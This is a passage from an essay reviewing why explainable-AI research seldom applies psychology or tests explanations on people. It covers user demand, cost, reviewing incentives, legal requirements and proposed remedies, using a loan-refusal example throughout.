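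It is harder to show that academic researchers build explanation methods for themselves. *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025) states this as a fact about data scientists and cites the 2017 asylum paper. But Miller and colleagues did not check who the methods they counted in that paper were meant for, so repeating their claim adds no evidence. The interviews in companies support the claim only indirectly.

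### Little demand from users

Organisations may also leave out explanations because they think users don't want them. In *Do We Care About Personalization and Explainability?*, Kareem, Willemsen and colleagues (2026) interviewed 15 engineers and product staff at nine news organisations, including the BBC and Der Spiegel. Seven of the nine personalised the articles they recommended. None reported using explainability algorithms for any purpose, although one interviewee thought their organisation's engineers "probably use everything".

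The interviewees gave several reasons for not explaining recommendations to readers. One said that only one person, a student, had asked about the recommender in its first year. Others worried about overloading readers or provoking complaints to the newsroom. Even those who liked the idea gave priority to work on the recommender itself, or lacked the time or data systems to provide explanations.

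One interviewee said that news sites had tried letting readers control their recommendations but gave it up because it made it harder to promote stories the sites considered important. The interviewee thought explanations posed a similar problem. If this attitude is common, better psychology won't persuade such organisations, because they have an interest in explaining little.

The lack of questions from readers is weak evidence that they have no use for explanations. Many readers may not realise that software chose the articles, and few will write to a newspaper about it. A bad news recommendation also usually does the reader very little harm, so a refused loan applicant has a much stronger reason to ask for an explanation. Among the people Dhaini and colleagues interviewed, seven called explainability a main requirement of their work, including people working in finance, medicine and the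 matching of CVs to jobs.

### Cost, deadlines and reviewing

A researcher facing a conference deadline can run a deletion test overnight, but a user study needs a design, ethical approval, participants and an analysis, and it may show that the method doesn't help. Moshkovitz and colleagues suggest that machine-learning researchers avoid user studies because of the expense and delay, but they call this anecdotal and provide no data.

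Testing explanations with people need not cost much when members of the public can take part. The 251 people in the first nutrition experiment on explanations took about 6 minutes each, or about 25 hours in total. At an assumed $15 an hour, their time would cost less than $400. Recruiting experts is a more serious obstacle. Suh and colleagues acknowledge that this is hard, and found that some evaluations involved only two or three experts.

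Cost can't be the whole explanation, because researchers in data visualisation face similar costs and most of their recent papers involve human participants. The fields may also differ in what reviewers expect. Of the 617 machine-learning papers that Moshkovitz and colleagues examined, 77% mainly proposed a new method. That could be because reviewers reward novelty above all, or because researchers prefer inventing methods to testing them.

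The claim that reviewing discourages user studies is a reasonable guess until there is direct evidence, which would not be hard to get. ICLR, one of the three conferences in that audit, publishes its reviews, including those of rejected papers. Researchers could compare the scores of XAI submissions with and without user studies, and count how often reviewers ask for a user study.

We know more about how people choose among existing methods. In the survey by Moshkovitz and colleagues, where respondents could give several reasons, 53% mentioned ease of implementation or good documentation, 47% popularity, and only 29% rigorous research. A method that is easy to install can therefore spread without evidence that it helps people, which weakens the incentive to test it.

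Only 35% of this group used automatic, quantitative measures to check their explanations, while 44% compared the explanations with expert knowledge. That comparison takes little effort and involves a person, but it mostly measures plausibility.

### A literature written for other readers

Someone who wants to build on the psychology of explanation has a lot to read. Miller and colleagues mention several hundred articles on explanation and a separate field on causality, written for a different audience, and do not think AI researchers can be expected to find their way through all of it. Hoffman and colleagues, who are mostly psychologists, call the literature "vast, if not overwhelming".

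Citation analysis gives this some support. *Trends and Trajectories for Explainable, Accountable and Intelligible Systems* (Abdul, Vermeulen and colleagues, 2018) maps research on explainable systems using 289 core papers and 12,412 papers that cite them. The map covers cognitive psychology and several areas of computer science, and shows that some areas were mostly isolated from the others. Another review from the same year, *Explaining Explanations*, acknowledges that this map revealed subfields of psychology and social science that its own analysis had missed. If people reviewing the field could miss these subfields, a researcher publishing a single method could easily miss them too.

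Jacovi's figures also suggest that computer scientists have no agreed set of psychological works to start from. The ten philosophy works that their XAI papers cite most account for 32% of their citations to philosophy, while the top ten psychology works account for only about 7% of their citations to psychology. Part of the difference may arise because psychology has more works to cite, and the database put some works in the wrong field.

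Miller's survey provided a rough test of whether the psychology is neglected because it is hard to find. The survey put the main findings in one place, in language that computer scientists can follow, and became one of the works they cite most. If difficulty finding the psychology had been the main obstacle, we would expect human testing to have increased afterwards, since the survey's readers would have learned why it matters. The audits show no such increase. The scattered literature is therefore probably a better explanation for why few researchers knew the psychology in 2017 than for why so few act on it now.

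### Explanations that seem obvious to their authors

Suh and colleagues noticed that papers that did not test their explanations on anyone often implied, and sometimes stated, that a method was "intuitively obvious" because its explanations were short or used ordinary language.

Kintsch's account of reading suggests that when a lender's engineer rereads "Your debt lowered your score by 6 points", they fill in the missing comparison and threshold without noticing. The sentence therefore seems complete to them, however carefully they check it.

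Working with specialists is not a reliable safeguard. Suh and colleagues cite research in which experts greatly overestimated how well they understood XAI methods they had helped create. This resembles the illusion of explanatory depth and suggests that people who have worked on an explanation should not be the only ones to judge it.

The evidence that this belief causes neglect is still thin. Suh and colleagues did not count how many papers made the claim, and an author might also call a method intuitive because they had no time for a user study and needed to write something. One way to tell whether authors hold the belief would be to ask them, before a test, what share of readers will correctly answer a question about the explanation. Authors who predict 90% when the result is 40% think their explanations are clear, while those who predict 40% know about the problem and have left out user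 testing for another reason.

### Principles that are hard to apply

The psychologists accept some of the blame. Mueller and colleagues admit that not all the principles they collected are "immediately actionable". Hoffman and colleagues say their twelve principles offer guidance and are not meant to solve immediate design problems. They suggest reading the principles as "cautionary tales" and leave the details to other publications.

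An engineer at the lender could follow some of this advice in an afternoon. For example, they could provide contrasts by replacing the average applicant with the foil and recalculating the shares. They couldn't program the principle that trust is a process, although it might lead a manager to keep measuring trust after the launch. The engineer would also have to decide what to do when principles conflict, as simplicity and completeness often do.

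If the difficulty of programming an idea affects its adoption, the ideas that are easiest to program should have spread furthest, and they roughly have. Counterfactuals have a goal that a computer can search for, and researchers have produced at least 100 methods for generating them. Moshkovitz and colleagues cite them as a rare example of a well-defined objective in XAI. But counterfactuals are also useful to the people affected, so ease of programming may not be the only reason for their success.

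Lack of training could make the principles even harder to apply. Mueller and colleagues write that many AI developers "understandably" don't know the methods of human-centred design. An obvious solution would be to add a psychologist to the team. XAI papers by authors from different fields have become more common, but Jacovi's figures show especially fast growth in medicine, so many of the new partners may be doctors. Doctors can judge whether an explanation makes medical sense, but they may know no more than the engineers about how to test whether people understand it.

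### What the law asks for

Legal rules could encourage neglect of these principles if a company can comply by disclosing information that nobody understands. The European Union's data protection law, the GDPR, requires "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions. US credit rules require lenders to give the principal reasons for refusing credit. A lender could argue that a list of three negative numbers satisfies both requirements.

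Some laws and standards ask for more than disclosure. One of NIST's four voluntary principles for explainable AI is that the intended readers should be able to understand the explanations. In the EU's AI Act, Article 13 requires high-risk systems to come with instructions that are "comprehensible" to the organisations using them, and Article 86 gives people a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of AI's role in certain decisions about them. But neither article sets out how to check whether anyone has understood. EU rules on medicines go further by requiring manufacturers to consult patients on whether the leaflet in the box is clear and easy to use.

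There is little evidence that these gaps have shaped XAI. In interviews with Bhatt and colleagues, financial firms described internal audits in which risk and legal teams reviewed each model. Such audits give builders a reason to write for auditors. Bhatt and colleagues also report that explainability sometimes became a "checkbox" when executives promoted it. But only three of the 34 people Moshkovitz and colleagues surveyed named regulatory compliance as a goal of their explanations. Most of the 34 were academics, so the law may matter more in banks.

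Practitioners in the study by Dhaini and colleagues complained instead that they could not tell what the AI Act required of them, and they wanted precise specifications. Such specifications could make things worse if they listed displays to provide, such as a chart of each input's share in the decision, because companies would then provide only those displays. Rather than displays, a specification could list questions that a reader should be able to answer after reading the explanation. For a refused loan, one question might be whether paying off a given amount of debt would have been enough for approval.

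### When neglect is reasonable

Neglecting these principles is sometimes harmless. Even Miller and colleagues, who first complained about this neglect, accept proxy tests, especially for early-stage methods, and consider purely computational problems worth studying.

The case for leaving out user studies is strongest when an engineer is looking for faults. Suppose the lender's clerks enter 99 missed payments whenever they don't know the number. An applicant with an income of 30 and a debt of 12 then scores 60 − 36 − 990 = −966, and the attribution gives missed payments a share of −990. The engineer will see at once that something is wrong. They can correct the record and confirm that the score is now sensible, without a study of whether they found the chart satisfying.

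This argument doesn't cover faults that engineers overlook, as the data scientists in the census exercise often did. Such faults stay hidden unless somebody has planted them on purpose, so a method for finding faults needs at least one test in which people who didn't invent it look for known faults.

Developing a method before testing it on people is sensible, provided that somebody tests it before it spreads. LIME (2016) and SHAP (2017) had already become standard tools by the time independent researchers showed how badly practitioners could misread SHAP's charts. Practitioners often choose methods because they are popular and easy to use, so they have no clear point at which to stop and ask for a test with people.

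Moshkovitz and colleagues discuss a more ambitious defence, that useful methods often come before the theory that explains them. Deep learning developed this way, and XAI might do the same. They reply that deep learning had a clear measure of success in predictive accuracy, which kept improving, while XAI has no comparable measure. This reply seems right for explanations meant for the public. A lender can send applicants misleading letters for years without any number in its records getting worse, so it will discover the problem only by testing whether applicants understand the letters.

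### Remedies and their effect on practice

One remedy is to start from the questions that users ask. Liao and Varshney (2022), in *Human-Centered Explainable AI (XAI)*, describe a bank of more than 50 questions, in nine groups, that Liao and other colleagues developed by interviewing 20 designers about 16 AI applications. Designers find out which questions their own users have, then look for a technique that answers them. The table applies the nine groups to the refused applicant.

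| Type of question | An answer for the refused applicant |
|---|---|
| How does it work in general? | The formula, with approval at a score of 20 |
| Why this result? | Income −10, debt −6, missed payment −10 |
| Why not the other result? | The score of 14 was 6 points too low |
| How could I get the other result? | With a debt of 10 instead of 12 |
| What could change without altering the result? | The debt, as long as it stayed above 10 |
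| What if an input were different? | An income of 32 would give a score of 18, still a refusal |
| How well does it perform? | How often people who scored just above 20 repaid |
| What data did it learn from? | Which past loans the lender used to set the weights |
| What can I do with the output? | Whether a loan officer can overrule a refusal |

The feature attribution directly answers only the second of these questions. Yet feature attribution was the most common kind of explanation in the interviews by Bhatt and colleagues, and 71% of the respondents to the 2026 survey had used it. The question bank may have helped particular teams, but it has not visibly changed which kind of explanation most people try first. Answering the last three questions also requires facts about the lender that no explanation algorithm can produce, so a team that begins with an algorithm is likely to leave those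 questions out.

Checklists address researchers more than designers. Moshkovitz and colleagues propose that reviewers and authors of XAI papers check five things:

- The paper defines what the explanation is for.
- An experiment could prove its main claim wrong.
- It tests faithfulness in a way that suits that purpose.
- It describes a concrete use.
- It tests the method with people in the intended setting, or with a stand-in that other work has validated for the task.

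The checklist appeared in 2026, too recently to have affected many papers. Checklists can also become a formality, as explainability did in some companies. A conference could test the checklist's effect by giving it to a random half of the researchers who plan to submit XAI papers, several months before the deadline. If their papers contained no more user studies than those from the other half, the checklist would not be worth requiring.

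Naveed and colleagues offer the most complete procedure for starting from users' mental models. In their work on fake reviews, they set out six steps:

1. Define the AI model.
2. Find out how users think about the task.
3. Have a language model write explanations in the users' terms.
4. Decide what the explanations should achieve.
5. Adapt them to the reader and the situation.
6. Test them with people.

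This makes a vague principle much easier to follow, but the example has a serious flaw. In the third step, Naveed and colleagues give the language model the text of a review and ask it to decide for itself whether the review is fake and give reasons. They do not tell it what the original detector relied on. The resulting explanation may give good reasons for suspecting a review without describing the system it is supposed to explain. Naveed and colleagues acknowledge that they did not measure faithfulness.

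We also can't tell from their ratings which quality improved. Ratings of satisfaction and understandability correlated at 0.99, so participants were probably reporting a general preference for one format. The study tested the explanations the procedure produced, and we do not yet know whether other teams will adopt the procedure or get better results with it.

Internal dashboards are the clearest example of explanation affecting everyday work, and they draw little on XAI research. Three of the news organisations that Kareem and colleagues studied had built them to show editors what the recommender was doing. At one, the recommender had linked an article about arson attacks at a synagogue to one about Holocaust Memorial Day, and the editors objected. An interviewee there said purpose-built displays helped the editors notice unsuitable pairings. At another, a product team member used a dashboard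 to show colleagues how far the recommendations reflected the organisation's values. Problems that staff found could lead to new rules for the recommender.

Editors who read these displays in a newsroom can complain to the builders and get the system changed. Most XAI methods have no reader with that power. Loan applicants, for example, can't make a lender change its system, so an auditor or regulator would probably have to test the explanations on their behalf.
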